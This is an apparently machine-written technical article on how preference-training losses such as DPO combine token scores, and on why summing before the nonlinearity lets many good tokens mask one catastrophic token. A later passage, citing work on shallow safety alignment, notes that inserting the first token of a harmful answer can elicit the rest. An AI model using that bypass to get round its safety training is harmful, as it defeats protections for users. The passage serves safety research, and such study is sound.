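# How the Order of Summing and Nonlinearity in a Training Loss Treats One Catastrophic Token and Many Small Errors

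## How preference training scores a response token by token

Preference training is a stage in making a large language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, people or another model mark the better response in each pair, and developers adjust the model so that text like the better response becomes more probable. Each mark covers a whole response, but the model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training loss, the number that training reduces, therefore has to combine many token-level quantities into one.

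A preference loss scores a response mainly by summing quantities over the tokens and applying a nonlinear function that flattens out once the model has moved far enough in the right direction. Most preference losses in use sum first and apply the function to the total, while a few apply the function to each token and then sum. The order matters for safety because summing first lets many slightly good tokens cancel one very bad one.

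### From token probabilities to a log-ratio

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already produced. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

A preference loss usually compares the model being trained with a fixed reference model on the same text. A token's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that token to the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses as its reference the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training on example answers. The trained model starts as a copy of this reference, so every log-ratio is initially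 zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I drink from this stream?", the response is "Boil it first", and each word is one token. With invented probabilities:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.405 |
| it | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.182 |
| first | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 |
| Whole response | 0.040 | 0.036 | −0.105 |

The bottom row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the log-ratios in the rows above (the last digits differ by rounding). The trained model has halved the probability of "first", but the probability of the whole response has fallen by only a tenth because the other two tokens became more likely.

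### From a difference of scores to a preference

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that response A beats response B to

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Only the difference of the scores counts. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 5 gives more than 99 percent.

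Older methods trained a separate reward model to supply the scores and then used reinforcement learning to raise them. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the objective of the older methods, which is to maximise the reward minus a constant, beta, times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Write P(y) for the trained model's probability of response y and R(y) for the reference model's. The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

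P(y) = R(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) / Z.

Z is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta · log(P(y) / R(y)) + beta · log Z.

Z is hopeless to compute, since it runs over all possible responses, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and so share it. In the difference r(A) − r(B) it cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, yields the DPO loss for a preferred response A and a rejected response B:

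loss = −log σ( beta · log(P(A) / R(A)) − beta · log(P(B) / R(B)) ).

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through one pair with beta at 0.1. The preferred response has a log-probability of −15.3 under the trained model and −16.1 under the reference model, so its score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The rejected response has log-probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5, so its score is −0.03. The difference is 0.11, the sigmoid of that is 0.527, and the loss is 0.64, slightly below the 0.693 at which training starts. The rejected response is still about twelve times as probable as the preferred one under the trained model, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how much each response's log-probability differs from its value under the reference model.

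In the original objective, beta sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, so a larger beta keeps the trained model closer to it. In the loss, beta multiplies every log-ratio, so it also determines how far the model must move before the sigmoid flattens out. At a beta of 0.1, which Roitman gives as the standard starting point, a score of 1 requires a summed log-ratio of 10, which makes the response about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, that is a gain of about 5 percent in the probability of each token.

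### Where the sum stands and where the nonlinearity stands

The formula above hides the tokens inside P(A) and P(B). To bring them out, define the token score z as beta times the token's log-ratio, with its sign set so that positive means movement in the desired direction. For a token of the preferred response, z is beta times the log-ratio; for a token of the rejected response, it is minus that. Because −log σ(u) equals log(1 + exp(−u)), the DPO loss becomes

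loss = log(1 + exp(−(sum of z over all tokens of A and B))).

Preference training sums over tokens first, then applies the log-sigmoid loss, log(1 + exp(−u)), once per pair of responses. The loss is 0.693 at u = 0 and 0.007 at u = 5. For negative u it soon approaches a straight line, reaching 5.007 at u = −5. For large positive u the curve is nearly flat. This is the region of saturation, where training receives almost no signal.

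Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached the same expression in *From r to Q* by treating each token as a separate action with its own reward and applying the Bradley-Terry model to the sums of those rewards. The result still has one sigmoid around the token sums, so treating tokens as separate actions does not by itself move the nonlinearity inside the sum. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives code from the original implementation, which takes total log-probabilities for each response and applies a single log-sigmoid to the difference between these totals. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

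The two orders are easiest to compare on one response. Take "Boil it first" as the preferred response, and let the scores of the rejected response add up to zero so that it drops out. A **sum-first loss** adds the token scores and then applies the nonlinearity once:

sum-first loss = log(1 + exp(−(z₁ + z₂ + z₃))).

A **per-step loss** applies the nonlinearity to each token score and then adds the results, or averages them:

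per-step loss = log(1 + exp(−z₁)) + log(1 + exp(−z₂)) + log(1 + exp(−z₃)).

With beta set to 1 for simplicity, the scores are the log-ratios in the table. The sum-first loss is log(1 + exp(0.105)), or 0.747. The per-step loss is 0.511 + 0.606 + 1.099 = 2.216, an average of 0.739 per token. The two losses are on different scales, so comparing their sizes is not very useful. Any three scores that add up to −0.105 produce the same sum-first loss, because the nonlinearity receives only their total. The per-step loss applies the nonlinearity to each score, so it also depends on how the scores are spread, and the function's curvature determines how strongly the loss reacts to an outlier.

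Training uses the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each model parameter, to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a higher score for a token would lower the loss, the step raises that token's probability when it belongs to the preferred response and lowers it when it belongs to the rejected one. The strength of this push is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the token's score.

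In DPO that slope is the same for every token of the pair, because all of them are inside one function. It equals σ(r(B) − r(A)), the probability that the current scores give to the wrong answer. In Roitman's example it is 0.47 for every token, from the first word of the preferred response to the last word of the rejected one. *GAW-PO* (2026), a recent proposal for weighting tokens, starts from the same observation, that standard DPO gives all tokens of a rejected response the same contribution, whether or not a particular token was the reason for the rejection.

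Most preference losses other than DPO are also sum-first. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, list nine preference losses. Some use a sigmoid, others a hinge (a function that is zero past a threshold and straight before it) or a square, but all nine sum or average over the response's tokens before applying the nonlinearity. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned a range of such losses under one protocol and found that the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. None of the losses they compared applies the nonlinearity per step, so their results don't show whether the order of sum and nonlinearity matters.

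*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a Bradley-Terry model at each token position t. The probability that the t-th token of the preferred response beats the t-th token of the rejected one is the sigmoid of the difference between the two tokens' scores. This assumes that a preference between whole responses holds at every position. However, a person who marked one response as better said nothing about its twelfth token, and by then the two responses may be in the middle of quite different sentences. Nguyen and colleagues add a correction weight for the difference between the two preceding texts, but they still rely on this assumption.

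They also point out that two earlier methods described as "token-level", TDPO and TIS-DPO, still rest on a Bradley-Terry model of the whole response. Both methods change the terms being summed but still apply the nonlinearity after summing.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

Length normalisation replaces the sum by the mean. On the three-token response:

length-normalised loss = log(1 + exp(−(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3)).

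With the numbers above, this is 0.711. The division happens before the nonlinearity, so a length-normalised loss is still a sum-first loss, and the average can still hide a bad token. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the two methods by their token weights, which are 1 in DPO and one over the length in SimPO.

Averaging over tokens instead of summing is meant to treat long and short responses fairly. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, replaces DPO's sum with the mean log-ratio. The stated reason is that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens, so a gap in reward partly reflects a gap in length. Meng and colleagues, whose SimPO loss drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability, found that removing the length normalisation led to longer and worse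 text. Roitman says that summing favours short responses instead, because every extra token adds a negative log-probability. That argument holds for raw log-probabilities but not for log-ratios, which can be positive or negative.

Normalising by length also has the same effect as dividing beta by n, the number of tokens in the response. *Limite 1B* sets beta to 5, which amounts to the customary 0.1 per token for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that normalising its loss significantly hurt results on the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard benchmarks, and notes the lower effective beta. Some of that damage may come from tuning, because a beta chosen for sums will be far too small for means.

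### A different question with the same name

The reinforcement-learning literature also uses "loss aggregation" in another sense, usually to mean how one averages already computed token losses over a batch of responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, call this "loss aggregation granularity". GRPO, a widely used method, first averages the token losses within each response and then averages across responses. DAPO, a later variant, pools all the tokens in the batch and averages once.

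The chapter on policy gradients in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two ways of averaging token losses. In its example, one response has five tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and another has ten tokens, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives (2.8 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.35, so a token in the short response carries twice the weight of a token in the long one. Averaging over all the tokens together weights them equally and gives 33 / 15 = 2.2.

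Both rules combine the token losses after any nonlinearity, which in these methods is clipping. Switching between them changes the weight of long responses relative to short ones but not the order of summing and nonlinearity. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) accordingly attributes the difference between the two rules largely to how much response length varies and how much it differs between successful and failed responses.

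## What makes one token catastrophic

A catastrophic token is a single token that makes an otherwise acceptable response unacceptable. A token can look catastrophic because training greatly changed its probability, because the response's success depends on it, or because it could cause harm when someone acts on the text. These properties often occur separately, and a loss built on log-ratios responds only to the change in probability.

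### Three definitions

Call the token y, and call the text before it (the prompt and all earlier tokens) s.

A **probability outlier** is a token whose log-ratio exceeds a limit c in either direction. A sensible choice of c lies just outside the range that covers most tokens of the same model.

A **decision point** is a token where the model's choice can substantially affect the outcome of the task. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the final answer is right, let V(s, y) be the probability of a yes if the model writes y after the text s and then finishes the response. The token y is a decision point if the model could plausibly have written another token y′ instead, and V(s, y′) differs from V(s, y) by more than a limit d.

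A **harm outlier** is a token that does damage in the world. Let H(s, y) be the expected damage when someone acts on the finished response. The token y is a harm outlier if, for some plausible alternative y′, H(s, y) exceeds H(s, y′) by more than a limit h.

Computing the log-ratio takes only one pass through each model. Estimating V requires many sampled completions for each alternative and a way to check them. H depends on facts outside the text, such as who reads it and what is on their disk. A preference label carries some information about success and harm, to the extent that the labeler noticed them, but it covers the whole response.

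Six cases show that a token can have some of the properties without the others. The probabilities are invented. Each word, number or flag counts as one token, and the limit c is 2.5.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Decides the task? | Does damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50" for "5" in a drug dose | 0.001 | 0.200 | +5.30 | yes | yes |
| "take" where "not" belonged, in "Do take this with alcohol" | 0.010 | 0.012 | +0.18 | yes | yes |
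| "--delete" in a command that copies photos to a backup | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.03 | no | yes |
| "1" for "99" as the answer to a sorting puzzle | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.41 | yes | no |
| "commence" for "start" | 0.0200 | 0.0002 | −4.61 | no | no |
| Any word, with one model's probability computed twice | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | −3.69 | no | no |

The wrong dose has all three properties, and it is the only harmful token here that a check on log-ratios would catch.

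The dropped "not" has no log-ratio because it isn't in the response. Only the word in its place has one. "Take" is improbable there under both models, but the log-ratio measures only how much training changed its probability, which is very little. The log-ratio is also small for any other mistake that the reference model is as likely to make as the trained model.

The "--delete" flag makes the copying program rsync delete every file in the backup that is missing from the source. Rsync copies the new photos with or without the flag, so a check for success passes. But a user who had cleared old photos off the laptop loses the only remaining copies. If every file in the backup is also on the laptop, the flag is harmless.

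The sorting puzzle comes from *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training on selected tokens. The prompt asks the model to sort five numbers in descending order and then give the first. The rejected answer ends in 1 instead of 99, which is wrong but harmless.

The last two rows are outliers only in probability. The spike in the final row is numerical noise, which arises because two programs can run the same model but round differently and so compute different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such gaps, measured in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), for about 12 million sampled tokens from each of two models. In an ordinary dense model, 99.9 percent of the gaps were at most 0.69 and the largest was 2.13. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters,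 those figures were 2.04 and 19.38. Log-odds exaggerate differences between probabilities close to 1, so a gap of 19.38 need not mean a log-ratio of that size. Still, these gaps arose without any training, and the text is the same whichever program computes its probability.

### How far single tokens move

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured token log-ratios after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback, a large set of response pairs scored by GPT-4. Most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the distribution of the lowest log-ratio in each response peaked around −10. A response therefore commonly contained a token that training had made about 22,000 times less probable.

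Despite those outliers, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, rose from 18.8 to 21.7 percent, but its average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 3.3 points. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses too, and Im and colleagues argue that answers can still improve because a few tokens account for most of the fall. They also tried a length-normalised version with a penalty that holds the combined probability of each pair near its starting value. The lowest log-ratios moved towards zero, while the overall distribution changed little. The win rate reached 25.0 percent, and the test average ended 3.0 points above its starting value. This suggests that the outliers had reduced the model's general ability somewhat, although the new loss also changed other things.

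In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a Mistral 7B model on the same data and averaged each vocabulary entry's log-ratio over its occurrences in held-out responses. A small share of the vocabulary had moved very far, and this share was larger when beta was smaller. Among the most affected tokens that occurred at least 100 times, training pushed down the end-of-sequence token the most. A model uses this token to stop writing, and models trained with a smaller beta generally wrote longer answers. This outlier had a visible effect on behaviour but did no direct harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the whole response does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

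An average over a token's occurrences can't show whether it is catastrophic, because the same token may be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 token types make up 55.1 percent of the responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. When a reward model ranked responses cut down to such frequent tokens, it agreed with the human labels 51.7 percent of the time, close to chance. It agreed 61.4 percent of the time when the frequent tokens were removed instead, and 56.7 percent when equally many random tokens were removed. More than half of the terms in a DPO sum may therefore carry almost no information about the preference. But one of the paper's lists of frequent tokens includes the full stop, which in many tokenizers is also the decimal point,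 and leaving that out can turn a dose of 2.5 mg into 25 mg.

Yoon and colleagues measured gradients instead of log-ratios. They took the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The norm of this gradient is its overall size, which indicates how strongly the token affects the model's parameters during training. In ten sampled sentences under Llama-3-Base 8B, most tokens had small norms and a few had very large ones.

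This is compatible with DPO giving all token scores equal slopes, because the same slope can produce a larger parameter gradient for some tokens than for others. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so the slope of p is multiplied by 1,000 for a token with a probability of 0.001 and by 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that less probable tokens had larger gradient norms throughout training. Ten sentences are a small sample for judging the shape of a tail, but the arithmetic supports the link with low probability. A token can also have a large gradient without an extreme log-ratio, since a word with a probability of 0.001 under both models has a log-ratio of zero and usually a large gradient.

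### How few tokens decide the outcome

In structured output, one can mark the deciding tokens by their role. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, trained models to turn text into JSON, a format of nested labels and values. They counted a token as critical if it belongs to a label, a passage of evidence or a link between records. Brackets, commas and field names make up most of the rest. Critical tokens were 20.0 percent of the output for PV-Miner, a set of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4 percent for SciERC, a set of annotated scientific texts. A SciERC output can run to 3,112 tokens, so even a small share can be many tokens. These shares are based on role, so they don't measure how much the result would change if a given token changed.

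*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tests this directly for mathematical reasoning. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each position, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of each trained version, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL version.

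The team then let one model write, but drew the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The base model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 8 percent. Replacing about 38 of its tokens per response with tokens from SimpleRL raised this to more than 25 percent, roughly SimpleRL's level. Replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens per response with base-model tokens lowered its accuracy from 25.5 percent to below 8.3 percent. DAPO started at 44.8 percent, and erasing its gain took about 173 base-model tokens per response, or a tenth of the response.

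A high divergence doesn't require an extreme log-ratio. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.80, with the entire increase taken from one other token. The log-ratio is only 0.98, but the divergence is 0.13, above the 0.1 at which the team classed a position as highly divergent. A token that falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 has a log-ratio of −6.9, but the divergence is only about 0.0003, because the model would rarely have written that token even before training. Decision points tend to occur where two continuations are both likely, and the most extreme log-ratios occur for tokens that are rare under at least one of the models.

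The replacement tokens in this experiment mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have called the two choices interchangeable. This casts some doubt on the "commence" row in the table. Even a synonym can change how a long chain of reasoning continues, and one has to sample completions to see whether it does.

The token that begins an error may also differ from the one that causes the harm. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, used GPT-4 to correct only the undesirable parts of rejected responses, so that the differences between the two versions marked the wrong passages. During DPO training, the first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability, and the tokens after it had notably higher ones. For example, once a model has written the first word of a wrong name, the remaining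 words become more probable. A check for improbable tokens would flag the start of the error but miss the rest, even if the harmful part comes later.

### Diffuse error

Diffuse error is a total error about as large as that of one catastrophic token, but spread over many tokens so that each log-ratio stays within the limit c. For example, a 200-token response with a log-ratio of −0.05 on every token has the same total, −10, as a 200-token response with −10 on one token and zero on the rest. Each token in the first response has lost only about 5 percent of its probability.

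Harm can also be spread across many tokens. Suppose a long summary of a drug trial says "can" instead of "may" in one place, "many patients" instead of "some patients" in another, and has dozens of similar changes. No single change makes the summary unacceptable, but together they give the reader a wrong idea of the drug.

Diffuse error is arguably the greater danger. A test that passes every token whose error is within c allows a total error of n times c in a response of n tokens, so it becomes weaker as responses get longer. Even a limit of 0.05 allows a total of 10 over 200 tokens and 400 over 8,000, the maximum length in the Qwen team's token-swapping runs. Im and colleagues average over tokens in their penalty partly because small changes per token can greatly alter the probability of a response hundreds of tokens long.

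*Sparse but Critical* supports the argument with an experiment in which accuracy fell smoothly as more tokens were swapped, with no threshold at which it collapsed. The decline built up over many steps, most of which a human reviewer would have accepted. The paper also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the base model at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so widespread change may be the normal result of some kinds of training. Widespread change is also harder to repair, because an editor can delete a wrong flag but has to rewrite the text to remove a slant.

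However, the Qwen team chose its positions with a per-token test, the divergence threshold, so at least one single-token test could flag the swapped tokens even though they looked innocent to a reader. Small shifts also accumulate quickly only if they have the same sign. Over 2,500 tokens, log-ratios of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.5, against 25 if all the signs agree. A serious error spread over many tokens therefore needs a common cause, such as a slant in the training data. Such a cause leaves traces in many responses, where an auditor can look for it, but a destructive flag in a shell command can do its damage the first time it appears.

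## Summing before or after the nonlinearity: the mathematics

The log-sigmoid loss is l(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). For a response of n tokens with scores z₁ to zₙ and total S = z₁ + … + zₙ, the two losses are

sum-first loss = l(S)

per-step loss = l(z₁) + … + l(zₙ).

The scores already include beta. The slope of l at z is −σ(−z), so raising the score always lowers the loss, at a rate of σ(−z), which is between 0 and 1. This rate is the token's **weight**. It is nearly 1 for a very negative score, 0.5 at zero and 0.007 at z = 5, where the function is nearly flat.

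The function's second derivative, σ(z) · σ(−z), is positive everywhere, so the function is also strictly convex and the weight keeps shrinking as the score rises. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same for the Bradley-Terry loss as a function of the difference between two scores.

### The sum-first loss depends only on the total

If any one score rises by a small amount, S rises by the same amount. The slope of l(S) with respect to that score is therefore the slope of l at S. Every token gets the same weight, σ(−S), which depends on the token's own score only through the total.

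Fodeh and colleagues show that the loss can fall even as a correct token becomes less probable, which they call preferred-token erosion. Suppose one training step lowers the log-probability of a correct label in the preferred response by 2, raises that of the rest of the response by 0.5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. The margin between the responses grows by 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5, so the loss falls although the label has become about seven times less probable. In general, a preferred token can lose any amount d as long as the other tokens of the pair together add more than d to the margin. Fodeh and colleagues point out that rare labels, where the model is least sure to begin with, are especially exposed.

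They also show that the tokens before the first difference between the two responses drop out of DPO. Such a token has a score of z in the preferred response and −z in the rejected one, so it adds nothing to the total, whatever its probability. A per-step loss that scores the two responses separately contains l(z) + l(−z) instead, which is smallest at z = 0 and so pulls the shared token back towards its reference probability. The per-step loss of Nguyen and colleagues doesn't do this, because it takes the difference of the two scores at each position before applying the function, and that difference is always zero for a shared token in a shared context.

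### For a fixed total, the per-step loss is smallest when all scores are equal

Take two tokens with scores a and b, where a is the lower. Raise a by a tiny amount e and lower b by e, which leaves the total unchanged. The loss at a falls by about e · σ(−a) and the loss at b rises by about e · σ(−b). Since a is lower than b, σ(−a) is larger than σ(−b), and the sum of the two losses falls. The same move improves any response that still has two unequal scores, so at the minimum every score equals S/n:

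l(z₁) + … + l(zₙ) ≥ n · l(S/n).

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function. For a given total error, the per-step loss is larger when the error falls on one token than when it is spread over many, and it is smallest when the error is spread evenly over all tokens.

### The per-step loss is never below the sum-first loss

For two tokens, the exponential of the per-step loss is

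(1 + exp(−z₁)) · (1 + exp(−z₂)) = 1 + exp(−z₁) + exp(−z₂) + exp(−(z₁ + z₂)).

The outer terms on the right, 1 and exp(−(z₁ + z₂)), add up to the exponential of the sum-first loss. The two terms between them are positive, so the product is larger. With n tokens the product still contains 1 and exp(−S), and everything else in it is positive. Taking logarithms gives

l(z₁) + … + l(zₙ) ≥ l(S),

with equality only for a response of one token. Since l(z) is −log σ(z), this is the same as saying that the product of the sigmoids is at most the sigmoid of the sum.

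The product can be read as a probability. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities that each of its tokens beats its counterpart. Under this definition, every comparison has to come out right, whereas a sum-first loss uses only one overall comparison. An untrained model has a sigmoid of one half at every token, so on 100 tokens the per-step loss starts at 69.3 and the sum-first loss starts at 0.693.

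Because the per-step loss is an upper bound, pushing it close to zero forces the sum-first loss down too, but it isn't necessarily the better loss to train on. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the two-score version of the inequality for ORPO and ASFT, which differ in just this way. ORPO applies one log-sigmoid to the difference between the two responses' scores, while ASFT applies a separate log-sigmoid to each score and adds the results. When they trained the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model with each method, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and ASFT reached 16.4 percent. They explain the gap by arguing that separate terms use model capacity to shift both scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change a loss on the difference. ASFT's nonlinearity acts on whole responses, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tokens, but it suggests that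 cancellation inside the nonlinearity can be useful.

### Three examples with numbers

The table applies both losses to the scores of four invented responses. In example (a), two responses have the same total error, but it falls on a single token in one and is spread across all tokens in the other. In (b), the tokens around the bad one have improved slightly. In (c), training has suppressed only the first token of a rejected response.

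| Token scores | Sum-first loss | Per-step loss | Sum-first weight, every token | Per-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) one at −10, 99 at 0 | 10.0 | 78.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 on the bad token, 0.5 on each other |
| (a) 100 at −0.1 | 10.0 | 74.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 on each |
| (b) one at −10, 99 at +0.2 | 0.000055 | 69.2 | 0.000055 | 1.0 on the bad token, 0.45 on each other |
| (c) one at +20, 19 at 0 | 0.000000002 | 13.2 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 on the first token, 0.5 on each other |

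### One large error against many small ones

The sum-first loss is the same for both responses in (a), because both totals are −10. The per-step loss is 78.6 for the concentrated error and 74.4 for the diffuse one, a difference of only about 6 percent. Most of each figure is the 69.3 that 100 neutral tokens would produce. Above that level, the concentrated error adds 9.3 and the diffuse one adds 5.1, a ratio of 1.8.

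The ratio isn't higher because a token's weight can't exceed 1 and a neutral token already has a weight of 0.5, so the log-sigmoid can at most double the weight of a bad token relative to its neutral neighbours. A score of −1,000 would get about the same weight as a score of −10. The bad token has 1 percent of the total weight in the sum-first loss and about 2 percent (1.0 out of 50.5) in the per-step loss. The per-step loss therefore does little to concentrate training on the catastrophic token, at least with this function.

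The catastrophic token's share of the parameter update can exceed 2 percent, because improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients of their own. This is true whether the loss sums before or after the nonlinearity.

Summing first reacts more strongly to diffuse error. A hundred scores of −0.1 add up to −10 before the nonlinearity is applied, so the weight on every token rises from 0.5, its value in an untrained model, to 1.0. The per-step loss applies the nonlinearity to each score separately, and each score is close to neutral, so the weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.52.

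### Good tokens that switch off the correction

In (b), the 99 good tokens contribute 19.8 and the bad token contributes −10, so the total is 9.8 and the sum-first loss has saturated. Every token, including the bad one, gets a weight of 0.000055. In the per-step loss, the bad token keeps a weight of 1.0, about 18,000 times as much.

Suppose beta is 1 and the bad token is the "5" in the correct dose of a drug, in a preferred response. A score of +0.2 means training has made a token 22 percent more probable, and a score of −10 means training has made it 22,000 times less probable. The whole response is now about 18,000 times more probable than under the reference model. But even if the reference model was certain of the "5", the trained model writes it less than once in 20,000 attempts when it reaches that point. DPO still gets almost no further training signal from this response.

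The switch from correcting the catastrophic token to ignoring it happens within a narrow range of scores for the good tokens. If the good tokens each score 0.10, which makes them 11 percent more likely than before, the total is −0.1 and the weight is 0.52. If they each score 0.15, which makes them 16 percent more likely, the total is 4.85 and the weight falls to 0.008. In a longer response, a smaller gain per token is enough to cause the switch. In a pair, the tokens of the rejected response can also offset the catastrophic token by becoming less probable.

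Compensation needs both the sum and the saturation. If the function were linear, the good tokens could still offset the bad one in the value of the loss, but the weight on the bad token would never change. If the function saturated separately at each token, good tokens could reach the flat region while the bad one stayed outside it. In DPO, all the tokens in a pair reach the flat region together.

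What ends in the per-step loss, then, is the ability of good tokens to switch off the correction of a bad one. Trade-offs between tokens remain possible. The per-step loss in (b) is 69.2, slightly *below* the 69.3 at which training would start, so in the total the small gains have already paid for the disaster. Two things limit such trades:

- The terms are unfavourable. In the sum-first loss, a gain of 0.1 on a good token exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on the bad one. In the per-step loss of example (b), the bad token's weight is 2.2 times that of a good token, so it takes a gain of about 0.22 to offset the same loss.
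- A token's loss can't go below zero, so a neutral token can save at most 0.693 by improving. All 99 together can save at most 68.6, and a single token at −70 costs more than that. In a sum-first loss there is no such limit.

Whether the bad token recovers also depends on the model, because all the tokens share its parameters. Updates that improve 99 tokens may keep making the hundredth worse. The per-step loss guarantees only that the hundredth token keeps contributing a gradient toward reducing its own error.

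### A rejected response with one suppressed token

Example (c) shows compensation in a response that training should make less likely. With beta at 1, a score of 20 means the first token has become about 485 million times less probable. This makes the whole response practically impossible, so the sum-first loss stops lowering its probability. The other 19 tokens are exactly as probable as before, given the tokens that precede them.

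*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes the extreme case. A model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, and the rest of the answer, given that first token, a probability of one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, so any loss that penalizes only that probability is as low as it can be. But anyone who can insert the first token into the model's reply will get the rest of the answer.

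The per-step loss keeps a weight of 0.5 on each of the 19 remaining tokens, so it continues to lower their probability in a context the model itself would almost never reach. This is useful if something else may put the model in that context. But some of those tokens will be words like "the" and "of", and the loss pushes them down as hard as the name of a dangerous ingredient, because all of them have a score of zero.

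The numbers in (c) are extreme, and a smaller beta makes them less so. At a beta of 0.1, a log-ratio of −20 on the first token gives a score of only 2, so the sum-first weight is 0.12 instead of nearly zero. Training continues at about a quarter of its initial strength.

### What length normalisation changes

Dividing the total by the number of tokens turns the 9.8 of example (b) into 0.098. The loss is then 0.645, and the sigmoid factor is 0.476, far from saturation. The slope is also divided by 100, so each token's weight is 0.476/100, or about 0.0048. That is still 86 times the weight in the unnormalised loss.

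Normalisation keeps the bad token from being ignored, but only because it lowers the effective beta, and the token still gets the same gradient as each of the 99 good ones. The loss of 0.645 is below 0.693, so the response counts as improved by this measure too.

Each response in a pair usually has its own divisor, so token weights are equal within a response but differ between the two. Fodeh and colleagues normalise this way because their outputs vary so much in length, from 35 to 1,140 tokens in one dataset. At those extremes, a token in the short response weighs about 33 times as much as a token in the long one, whether or not it is wrong.

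The same holds for unlearning, which trains a model to forget certain texts. NPO (negative preference optimization), a common unlearning loss, keeps only the rejected half of DPO. Its variant SimNPO drops the reference model and normalises by length. *CALIBURN* (2026) derives the gradient weights of both and notes that each applies a single weight to the entire sequence, so neither can adjust the training of one token relative to another.

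### When the order hardly matters

The two losses are identical for a response of one token. They also agree at the start of training, when the model equals its reference, because every score is zero and so every weight is 0.5 under either order. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) measured the weights of NPO, scaled to start at 1, during the first pass over the data. The weights varied a good deal, but most were still close to 1, so the loss behaved much like one with no saturation.

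In between, the question is how far l departs from a straight line. The second derivative of l is never more than 1/4, a bound that *Generalized Low-Rank Update* (2023) lists among the standard properties of the logistic loss. It follows that l(z) differs from log 2 − z/2 by at most z²/8. When all the scores and their total are small, therefore,

sum-first loss ≈ log 2 − S/2

per-step loss ≈ n · log 2 − S/2.

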